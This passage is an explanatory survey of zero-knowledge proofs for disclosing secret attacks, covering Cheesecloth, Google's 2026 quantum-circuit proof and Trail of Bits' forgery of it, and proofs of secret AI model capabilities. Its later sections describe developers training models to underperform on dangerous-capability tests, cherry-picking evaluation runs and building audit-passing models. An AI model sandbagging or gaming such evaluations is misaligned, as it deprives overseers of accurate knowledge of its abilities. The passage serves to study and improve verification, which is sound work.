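DARPA began funding this work through a programme called SIEVE. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) announced the first results from two teams. The software company Galois proved in about eight minutes that it knew of a flaw in GRIT, a program that prepares images for the Game Boy Advance console. The security company Trail of Bits worked on the MSP430, a small processor used in embedded devices, and proved that it could open a smart lock. Its statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer took 23 to 256 seconds to verify them.

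*Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a tool Galois built next, which could handle much larger programs. The tool converts source code into instructions for a simplified processor and produces the circuit. The researchers tested it on three flaws that were already public, including Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The later times in the last column are from Galois' *SIEVE*.

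| Program | Steps executed | Multiplication gates in circuit | Time in 2023 paper | Data exchanged | Time in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | 324 million | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB | 1 min 33 s |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 79,000 | 8.4 billion | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB | 10 min 29 s |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 160 billion | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB | 7 h 45 min |

The Heartbleed circuit needed more than 120,000 gates for each step of the program. The researchers ran the proofs on a 128-core machine with two terabytes of memory, although they used much less than that. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 37 hours and 460 gigabytes for Heartbleed.)

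In GRIT and FFmpeg, the forbidden state was a memory error, which a single run of the program can show. Heartbleed was harder to prove because it leaked information. The obvious way to prove a leak is to run the program twice with different passwords and show that a stranger receives different output, but this doubles the work. Cheesecloth instead labelled each password with the user whose connection it belonged to, and tracked the label through memory. The proof succeeded when data with one user's label was sent over another user's connection. The resulting circuit was about 31 per cent smaller than one that ran the program twice.

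These proofs were interactive, so the verifier had to be online throughout and could not use the proof to convince anyone else. Green and colleagues produced proofs that anyone could check later, and worked from the compiled program instead of its source code. They tested their system on hacking exercises for the MSP430 microcontroller. It processed 216 instructions a second, and each instruction added 119 kilobytes to the proof, so an attack of 10,000 instructions would take about 46 seconds and produce a proof of 1.2 gigabytes.

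### General-purpose provers

In *State of the Art Report* (October 2022), Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues surveyed 128 papers on proving that a computer had done a calculation correctly. Their impression was that the available systems worked only for fairly small calculations and special purposes.

This has since changed, largely because blockchain companies needed efficient proofs for huge numbers of transactions. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, can prove that it ran an ordinary program correctly. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) explains that a developer can write the program in a common language such as Rust instead of designing a circuit. Maria could write a checker that takes her attack as a secret input, runs it against a copy of the target and outputs "yes" if the target reaches the forbidden state. The zkVM would then prove that the checker output "yes".

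The proofs are also much smaller. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh put proofs in Groth16, a popular system, at 128 to 192 bytes for calculations with up to about 17 million constraints. For longer calculations, a prover can split the work and produce one proof that all the partial proofs are valid. A verifier can check the result in milliseconds even if the calculation took hours, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026).

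Groth16 relies on elliptic curves and on a trusted setup, a preparatory step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers or has broken the curves can forge proofs. If Maria claims to have broken elliptic-curve cryptography, she should use a proof system that relies only on hash functions. Proofs in such a system are tens of kilobytes long.

Convenient proof tools have brought new ways for a proof to be wrong. A zkVM works in several stages, and *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* points out that users have to trust each one separately. In September 2026, a thief used a forged withdrawal to take about $1.9 million from a payment system called Payy. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains that Payy's own circuit was correct, but the proof software underneath it had a bug. The compiler that translates the developer's code for the zkVM can also introduce errors. In one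 example, a program that should have darkened an image returned the original pixels, and the zkVM would have produced a valid proof of this wrong result.

These bugs matter more than usual here because a person or an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software might find one in the prover and use it to "prove" an attack that does not exist. Tom would be safer if Maria gave him proofs from two unrelated systems.

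### Clues in the public statement

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness but not the statement, which Tom has to read. Maria's statement names the program and the kind of failure, and usually gives a limit on the number of steps. The Heartbleed proof did not mention the faulty function, but it revealed that the leak took at most 1.3 million steps and used only simple copying, and it disclosed an upper limit on the length of the malicious request. Just knowing that a flaw exists might be enough to make an attacker with a good bug-finding tool look for it.

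Maria can hide the true running time by adding useless steps, but this slows the proof. Other ways of speeding up a proof also leak information. For example, if she tailors the circuit to the path her attack takes through the program, the circuit helps to show where the flaw is. She could also make the statement vaguer, but then it would be less useful to the people who have to judge the danger.

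The statement being proved must also rule out innocent explanations. Anyone who knows a lock's code can truthfully say "I know an input that opens this lock." Baron said that Trail of Bits had in effect locked the smart lock and thrown away the key before opening it. Green and colleagues warn that a badly chosen statement can produce a valid but meaningless proof.

### Differences from the real machine

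The proof is about a model of a computer, and the real one may behave differently. Green and colleagues' method cannot cover attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of memory chips or hidden details of a processor's design. A company may also have compiled its software differently or put a firewall in front of it. Even when the model is accurate, the proof may show less than a reader assumes. The image that triggered GRIT's memory error exposed a real flaw, but on Linux it only set off a safety check, which is far short of taking over someone's computer.

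A proof can also make an unreliable attack look reliable when the defence is random. Many systems load a program at a random place in memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Suppose there are 256 possible places and Maria's attack works for only one. If she produces the proof alone, she can try different places until the attack succeeds, and the finished proof will look the same as one for an attack that always works. In a live proof, Tom can choose the place himself and repeat the test.

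### Getting the flaw repaired

A valid proof gives the software's developers a reason to act, but it does not tell them what to repair. Galois, in *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*, presents Cheesecloth as a way to pressure companies that ignore reports. Green and colleagues suggest that a company could check the proof, agree a price and put the money in escrow until the researcher hands over the attack. If nobody maintains the software any more, the researcher could warn people to stop using it by publishing the proof.

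They also argue that such proofs would not meaningfully help blackmailers. That seems optimistic, because a company can dismiss an anonymous threat as a bluff but would have to take a valid proof seriously. A proof also doesn't stop someone else from finding the same flaw while the two sides negotiate.

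## Google's 2026 proof of a secret quantum attack circuit

Earlier zero-knowledge proofs of attacks mostly concerned flaws that people already knew about. At the end of March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used one to announce a new result that it was keeping secret. With co-authors from Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation, the group had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources the attack would need and includes a proof that the group had the central part of it, but omits the design.

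Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, websites and encrypted messages. As in drand's network, the public key is a fixed point on a curve multiplied by a secret number. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly recover that number from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could do so with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one yet.

How big and fast that computer would have to be depends largely on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates the circuit needs. Logical qubits are the computer's memory, and each one consists of hundreds of physical qubits so that the machine can correct errors. Toffoli gates are operations that account for most of the running time. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million of them. Google announced one version with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,450 logical qubits and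 70 million Toffoli gates. Both need at most about half as many logical qubits as the earlier design.

### Why Google withheld the circuits

The main improvement came from Craig Gidney, a member of the group who had published similar work before and expected to publish this too. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that this time he met objections. He thinks the chance that a quantum computer able to break today's cryptography could exist within years is between 10 and 50 per cent. If one arrives that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, will not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a published attack could help attackers more than defenders. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and Gidney admits he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

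Babbush and colleagues compare withholding the circuit to the embargo that security researchers observe before they publish a software flaw. Such an embargo can be long if the flaw is hard to fix, and replacing the cryptography in a currency that nobody controls is very hard. But the group wanted to disclose the resources the attack requires, because people who overestimate them may put off the replacement.

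They also had a reason not to publish their numbers without proof. A cryptocurrency is valuable only while people trust it, so an unsupported claim that someone can soon break it does damage even if the claim is false. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, write that such a claim can itself be an attack on the system. They had contacted the US government before publishing, and urged other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs too.

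### The statement that Google proved

The proof does not cover the whole attack. It covers a circuit, or sequence of quantum operations, that adds two points on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Shor's algorithm spends most of its time on such additions. For the version with fewer qubits, the statement is that Google has a circuit that

- has a particular SHA-256 hash, which Google published;
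- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total;
- adds points correctly on all of 9,024 pseudo-random inputs.

The statement for the other version has limits of 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

Ordinary computers usually can't simulate a large quantum circuit, but they can simulate Google's circuits one input at a time. The circuits add two points, which is an ordinary calculation, and Google used only operations that an ordinary computer can follow. The quantum computer's advantage is that it can do the addition for a huge number of inputs at once. Google wrote a checking program that hashes the secret circuit, runs it on the test inputs and counts its qubits and gates. It ran the program inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produced a proof that the program had accepted the circuit.

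The published hash is a commitment to the circuit. A reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog objected that the hash might belong to some other file. Gidney replied in the comments on Aaronson's post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the proof rules this out, because the program hashes the same circuit that it tests.

### Why 9,024 tests are enough

There are far too many pairs of points to test them all, but Shor's algorithm still works if the circuit gets a few additions wrong. According to Babbush and colleagues, a circuit that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs makes the algorithm fail at most 1 per cent of the time. So they only needed to show that the circuit is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs.

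Suppose that it is wrong on more than 1 per cent. Its chance of passing one random test is then less than 0.99, and its chance of passing all of them is less than

0.99<sup>9024</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−130</sup>.

This is about as likely as guessing the results of 130 coin tosses in a row.

The argument fails if Google can choose the tests. The checking program therefore derives them from the circuit, by feeding the circuit's bytes into a hash function that produces a long stream of random-looking numbers. If Google changes a single operation, it gets 9,024 new test inputs. This is the Fiat–Shamir method again, with the hash function replacing a live questioner.

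Google could still make many slightly different versions of a faulty circuit and keep one that happened to pass. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes people doing this in a public competition to shrink the same kind of circuit. Competitors add pairs of operations that cancel each other out, which changes the tests but not the circuit's behaviour. A circuit that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes about once in 8,000 attempts, so this trick can easily hide the error. Hiding an error rate of 1 per cent would take about 2<sup>130</sup> attempts, which is impossible in practice. The tests are good evidence that Google's circuit is at least 99 per cent correct, but much weaker evidence that it is 99.9 per cent correct.

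### From one addition to the whole attack

Anyone can calculate the resources needed for the full attack from the proved limits. Shor's algorithm uses two 256-bit numbers, or 512 bits. A standard technique processes them 16 bits at a time, which takes 512/16 = 32 additions. The computer can look up the result of the first addition in a table, and some extra work on an ordinary computer replaces the last three, which leaves 28 additions.

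Each addition also needs three table lookups, and each lookup costs 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 gates. The total for the version with fewer qubits is therefore

(2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) × 28 ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates.

The attack also needs 16 more qubits to hold the bits it is processing.

| | Fewer qubits | Fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
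| Calculated for the whole attack | 1,191 qubits, 81 million gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million gates |
| Announced by Google | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

Google's announced figures include some margin for minor resource needs that the formula ignores. The gate counts are averages over the tests, because some gates operate only under certain conditions.

The most widely repeated figure, that a quantum computer could break a Bitcoin key in nine minutes, is not part of the proof. Babbush and colleagues assumed that the machine's control system reacts in 10 microseconds and that each Toffoli gate takes 50 per cent longer, or 15 microseconds. At that rate, seventy million gates take about 18 minutes. The machine can do half the work before it has the victim's public key, which leaves nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction,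 so a thief might have time to redirect a payment. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom hardware performs basic operations a hundred to a thousand times more slowly.

The proof also doesn't cover the estimate of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. That estimate assumes that about one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong and that each qubit connects to four neighbours. Engineers can dispute these assumptions without doubting the circuit. The proof gives only upper limits, so it doesn't show that these are Google's best circuits.

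### A forged proof with no gates at all

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed far better. The circuit had 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's own verification software accepted the proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that its researcher Keegan Ryan had found bugs in the checking program, and that the company had made no advance in quantum computing.

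One bug let Ryan hide gates from the counter. Each operation in the circuit file has a type, numbered from 0 to 17. The compiled program looked up this number in two tables, one to decide which counter to increase and the other to decide what to do. It did not check that the number was valid, presumably because every check adds to the computation needed to produce the proof. Ryan used numbers that were too large, so the program read past the end of the first table and into the second. It then carried out the operation without counting it. His circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates.

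The other bug let him break the rules of quantum computing. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The program did not check that the three qubits were different. If they are all the same qubit, a 1 flips to 0 and a 0 stays 0, so the gate erases the qubit. Real quantum gates can't do this because they must be reversible. Ryan used the trick to build an ordinary, irreversible calculation that passed as a quantum circuit. His first version had 1,288 qubits, so he had to find a more compact way to do the arithmetic before he could beat both of Google's circuits.

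Ryan exploited bugs in the checking program without breaking any cryptography. SP1 correctly proved that the program had accepted his file, but the program should have rejected it. Nobody could tell his proof from a genuine one by examining it, so once people knew about the bugs, Google's March proof was no longer good evidence by itself.

Google fixed the program and made new proofs. On 15 April, Babbush and colleagues posted a revised paper with a note about the bug. The new proofs come with a different verification key, which identifies the corrected program. The circuit hashes also changed. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are the same, but the program now hashes the original files instead of a converted form. Nothing in the proofs links the old hashes to the new ones, so outsiders can't confirm that the circuits are the same unless Google releases them. Someone who trusts only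 the corrected proofs therefore has evidence that Google had the circuits in April, but not that it had them in March.

Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust instead of removing it. Readers of Google's paper had to rely on a programming language, a compiler, a proof system and the people who wrote the checking program, whereas with an ordinary quantum computing paper they would rely on experts who have studied the circuit. Ryan credits Google with publishing that program and documenting it well, since he could not have found the bugs otherwise.

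### Bugs in the proof software

In April 2026, SP1's developers fixed a flaw in SP1 itself, unrelated to the ones that Ryan had used. SP1 splits a long calculation into pieces, proves each piece and then combines the proofs. GitHub Advisory Database's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) explains that in versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, the combining step left out a consistency check. A cheater could therefore build a combined proof from a partial proof that SP1 would normally reject. Nobody had shown how to use this to prove an arbitrary false statement, and the advisory does not mention Google's proof.

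Researchers have also tested six zero-knowledge virtual machines, including SP1, with an automatic bug-finding tool. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* reports 14 new bugs in four of them. Some would have let a cheater forge proofs, while others only caused crashes or wrong results. The developers have since fixed the bugs.

None of the 14 was in SP1, but this is weak reassurance. When the researchers tried their tool on 37 known bugs in the six systems, it found only two of the nine that were in SP1.

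Three of the systems had independently made the same mistake. The processor they imitate has a register that must always contain zero, and all three let a program overwrite it. Proofs from two unrelated systems may therefore share a weakness. A second system would also not have stopped Ryan's trick of erasing qubits, because the bug that allowed it was in Google's program and would have been present on any system that ran the program.

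### The circuits reappear in France

On 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher (2026), a researcher at the French institute Inria, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. His circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but roughly 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He described the design in full and released his code.

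| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Secret |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Public |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Secret |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Public |

The hardest part of adding two points is a division, which earlier circuits did with a version of Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly subtracts, swaps and halves one pair of numbers while updating a second pair that eventually gives the answer. Keeping both pairs in memory takes many qubits. Schrottenloher instead works through the first pair alone and records each choice, such as whether to swap. He then replays the record on the second pair. This saves qubits and lets him multiply or divide directly and skip several other multiplications.

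The idea of recording and replaying the choices came from an earlier Google paper about a different quantum algorithm, which also depends on efficient multiplication. Gidney writes that his group had explained the technique there four months before the announcement. The group knew that anyone who read that paper could work out the new circuits, and did not expect the secret to last the year. He congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match them.

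To make the proof meaningful, Babbush and colleagues also had to reveal that their circuit used a reversible version of an ordinary calculation and processed the secret numbers in blocks. They argued that neither detail would surprise an expert, since all recent designs did the same. Schrottenloher took the overall structure from their paper, including the block size and the number of additions, and could concentrate on the division.

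His circuits confirm that Google's figures were realistic. Other researchers can also study and improve them, which they can't do with a proof. But his testing was less thorough than Google's in one respect. To save time, he simulated whole steps, such as additions and comparisons, whereas Google's program ran every gate.

### The hint that a solution exists

Gidney now thinks that zero-knowledge proofs are the wrong way to share this kind of research, partly because a secret attracts attention. Few people work on quantum circuits, and he estimates that a famous unsolved puzzle could easily multiply the number working on a problem by a hundred. He mentioned a public challenge that people were setting up because of Google's paper.

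Such attention can produce results quickly. In the competition that Long and colleagues describe, which opened in late May, more than a hundred people working with AI agents had designed a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates by 26 July. Their task was slightly easier than Google's, because the circuit received one of the two points as ordinary data. A version adapted to Google's method needs 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, and gets about one input in 500 wrong. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Long and colleagues' paper and Google's.

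The competition's scoring program follows Google's design, including the 9,024 tests. Google had to publish its checking program so that people could trust the proof, but such a program can also score other people's attempts. That scoring is especially useful to AI agents, which can make a change, test it and try again thousands of times.

Gidney's second objection is that a problem is easier to solve when you know it has a solution. He gives the example of George Dantzig, a student who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Aaronson had predicted in April that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. One of his readers recalled that somebody had reconstructed an attack on ordinary cryptography in 2017, within a week of hearing that it existed.

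It is hard to say how much Google's announcement sped up the rediscovery, because other researchers were already working on the problem. Trail of Bits mentions a Chinese team that posted a space-saving method within days of the announcement, too soon for the announcement to have prompted the work. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) presents a later design that needs only 835 qubits but uses about two billion gates. Because the main idea was already in print, somebody might well have found the circuits in 2026 even if Google had said nothing. A secret that depended on an entirely new idea would probably last longer.

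The third objection is that a zero-knowledge proof can endanger the person who knows the secret. The proof hides the attack, but criminals and governments learn whom to threaten. Gidney was in little danger in 2026 because nobody had a quantum computer that could run his circuits. If such machines existed, he writes, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to drastically reduce the resources their attacks need.

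He concludes, "We should just publish openly." This is his opinion, not Google's policy, but he designed the circuits and helped write the paper that argued for withholding them. Aaronson heard similar advice in April from the cryptographers and security experts he most respects. He had compared Google's decision to that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The experts replied that their field had decades of experience with this question, and that the answer was to publish.

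The secret lasted only until June 2026, which weakens Google's argument for secrecy. An attacker can't use the circuits without a quantum computer, so withholding them helps only if they are still secret when such a computer arrives and some people are still using the old cryptography. Google plans to finish replacing its old cryptography by 2029, and other organisations may take longer.

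## Proving what a secret AI model can do

Google's secret circuit either adds two points correctly or it doesn't. An AI company may want to prove something less clear-cut, for example that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. Such a capability is a tendency to succeed over many tasks. The model might break into 60 networks out of 100, get a different result on a second run, and do much worse on another 100 networks. A proof therefore has to fix the exact model, the test and the rule for scoring the results.

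### From committed weights to a score

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a company can prove a test score without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and that the model with those weights reaches a public threshold score on the test questions.

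Nearly all the work lies in proving that the model ran correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums. A protocol called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms to *n* short rounds of challenge and response, so a sum with a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. For other functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic, the company fixes a table of inputs and their correct outputs, then proves that every pair the model used is in the table.

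The prover still has to account for every intermediate value, which is why these proofs used to be slow. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights computationally prohibitive.

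That was out of date by November. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-weight model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduced the proving work for a 70-billion-weight model by proving only a few randomly chosen parts of the computation.

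| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 s per run, on a CPU server | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, on one GPU | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 1,259 s for a sample of the computation, with room for eight tokens, on CPUs | No |

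These speeds are only roughly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, security level and what they check. The 1,259 seconds also exclude the slowest step, running the model in exact arithmetic, which took about 13 hours.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times the normal time for processing a prompt. Proving the results of an occasional test is still affordable. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, each totalling 4,096 tokens with its answer. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, proving every answer would cost $640 and occupy one GPU for nearly eleven days. Proving that a model had broken into a network would be much harder, because an AI agent may work through millions of tokens on such a task and Solberg's longest proof covered only 16,384.

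*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes something closer to a proof of a score. An auditor picks some text, and the company proves that its committed model gets a claimed score on it, measured by the quantity that training optimises. According to Xia and colleagues, this took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, although the proof covered only some of the model's operations. The score measures how well the model predicts text, so a good score doesn't prove that the model can attack a network.

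*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is faster but gives less certainty. The company commits to every intermediate value in the model's computation. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks that each value on it follows from the values one layer earlier. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's internal values, and the formal guarantee covers only the case where the company used a substantially different model. Other natural attempts to forge the computation also failed in the experiments, but a company that wants a better score needs to fake only some of the answers.

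### What a proof of the answers leaves open

Companies usually run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results and can give slightly different answers if the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. A proof requires one exact answer, so Sable and FlashProve use a version of the model that calculates with integers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model produced the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

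Song objects that the integer version isn't the model that customers use. This matters little if a company claims a dangerous ability, such as breaking into networks, because if the integer version can do it, the company has a model that can. It matters more if the company claims that its model is harmless, since the original may be more capable than the integer version.

A company can also exploit the randomness in a model's answers. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If the company controls the randomness, it can run each question a hundred times and prove only the best answer, which is selective opening again. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices partly from a number that the client supplies. FlashProve does not check the random choices, according to Solberg, and by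 default each of its proofs covers a single token, the one the model rates most likely.

A test can also leak the model's weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little about them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. The test with 10,000 questions would give an outsider about half the proofs needed.

### Full marks on questions the company has seen

A commitment stops a company from switching models after an audit. In July 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* showed that a company can cheat without switching models if it sees the auditor's test before it commits.

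Its main example is an insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible. The auditor will test the insurer's model on past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The insurer builds its training data from that test:

1. It includes every claim in the test, with the correct outcome.
2. It adds near copies of each claim, with one number nudged slightly up or down, and labels them all "deny".
3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, in the ordinary way.

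The tree decides every claim in the test correctly and denies almost all others. A customer whose claim matches one in the test, except that she is a few months older, may get nothing. The insurer could even add a valid proof that it trained the tree correctly, because the manipulation is in the data.

The researchers tried a version of this on six public datasets, including records on income, credit and crime. They gave the auditor 1,000 cases from most of them and set aside 30 per cent of each dataset to test how the model would perform in use. They made each false label the opposite of the right answer, instead of always "deny". A model could pass the audit with over 99 per cent accuracy but score under 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same source, which is worse than tossing a coin. The attack still worked when the company had seen only a small part of the audit data. Standard statistical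 tests often failed to detect anything odd about the training data, because the researchers had padded it with extra copies of the audit cases.

They also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as designed, and the other three would be if the auditor used public test data, as their designers had suggested. The cryptography is sound, and each proof correctly shows how the model did on the audit data, but people want to know how it will do on other data.

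Most of these experiments used decision trees, and the ones on neural networks were only preliminary. But language models have a well-known version of the problem, because the huge collections of text they learn from may include the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models.

### Fresh questions after the commitment

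To prevent a company from building its model around the test, the auditor draws fresh cases at random only after the company has committed to its model. The company then proves its model's score on those cases.

The auditor also needs enough cases to rule out luck. If it draws *n* cases and allows a margin of *δ*, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than *δ* is at most

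2*e*<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>.

Suppose the auditor wants to pass models that are wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 points, the auditor passes any model that gets up to 7 per cent of the cases wrong. It then has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing a model that meets the standard, or of passing one whose true error rate is above 9 per cent. With only 500 cases, the same confidence requires a margin of almost 9 points, so a pass would show only that the true error rate is below about 22 per cent.

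Ten thousand past insurance claims are easy to find, but experts would need a long time to write ten thousand new problems in virology or network intrusion. The auditor could use those problems only once, because the company has to see them to produce the proof and could then train its next model on them.

### Secure hardware and the Gemini trial

Secure hardware lets an auditor keep its questions hidden from the company, so it can use them again. An enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip, encrypts everything in its memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the running software. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check which program will handle their data before they send any. The company puts in its model, the auditor puts in its questions, and only the agreed results come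 out. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, far below that of a cryptographic proof.

A November 2026 paper reports what it describes as the first such test of a company's proprietary frontier-class model on another organisation's secret questions. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The paper describes how the tests worked but reports no scores.

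Both sides had to trust Intel and Nvidia, which made the chips. AVERI also had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud. Google also ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code for running the model because it was proprietary. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system to check that it matched the published source.

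The trial still made it much less likely that the questions would end up in Google's training data by accident, but it gives weaker protection against a company determined to steal them. Members of the public, who saw neither the questions nor the answers, would have to trust AVERI's judgement of the results as well. They would also want to know that the model in the enclave was the one Google offers to customers. Google could show this by publishing a commitment to the weights and having the enclave check the weights against it.

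*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for countries that don't trust each other's companies. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, built to an open design, that could verify a model's test results without revealing the model. Nobody has built this yet, and the design would have to withstand tampering by governments.

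### Looking capable and looking safe

A developer that wants to impress investors has a reason to inflate its model's score. It can train the model on the test, or test many versions and announce only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. Fresh questions prevent a company from training on the test. To prevent selective reporting, the auditor has to make the company commit to every version it tests and report all the scores.

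A developer that wants to avoid regulation may prefer a low score, and could train its model to do badly on dangerous subjects. Fresh questions don't prevent this, because a model trained to fail at chemistry will also fail new chemistry questions. Petrie and colleagues call this a "very difficult open problem". They think hardware could plausibly check that a model wasn't trained to underperform, but that this would be very hard while keeping the training private. A high score on fresh questions is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Even without deception, a model may do well on a safety test like AILuminate because it refuses to give harmful answers, even though it may be able to produce them.

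A zero-knowledge proof also needs a scoring rule that a program can apply. Such a rule is easy to write for multiple-choice questions, or for a break-in where the model has to retrieve a secret code. But if a model writes a plan for growing a dangerous virus, it takes an expert, and perhaps a laboratory, to tell whether the plan would work. The company could prove that its committed model wrote the plan, but an expert would still have to judge it. The company could also have a second AI model grade the plan and prove that this model ran correctly, but everyone would then have to trust the second model's knowledge of virology.

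Publishing the test can also be dangerous. Tom needs to know how hard the questions were to understand what a score of 90 per cent means, but a detailed exam on making nerve agents, with a marking scheme, would help anyone who wanted to make them. The company could keep the questions secret and publish only a commitment to them. Tom would then have a valid proof that the secret model scored 90 per cent, but he couldn't tell whether the test was any harder than school chemistry. He would need someone he trusts, such as AVERI, to read the questions and tell him whether they were hard.

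## Secret cryptographic discoveries revealed decades later

Government agencies have made important discoveries in cryptography and kept them secret, without leaving a sealed envelope or hash that outsiders could check when the facts came out decades later. In two of the best-known cases, other researchers had by then published the same discovery. Their publications confirmed that the secret results were correct, but made the earlier dates harder to prove, because anyone who has read a published method can write it down and backdate it.

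### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

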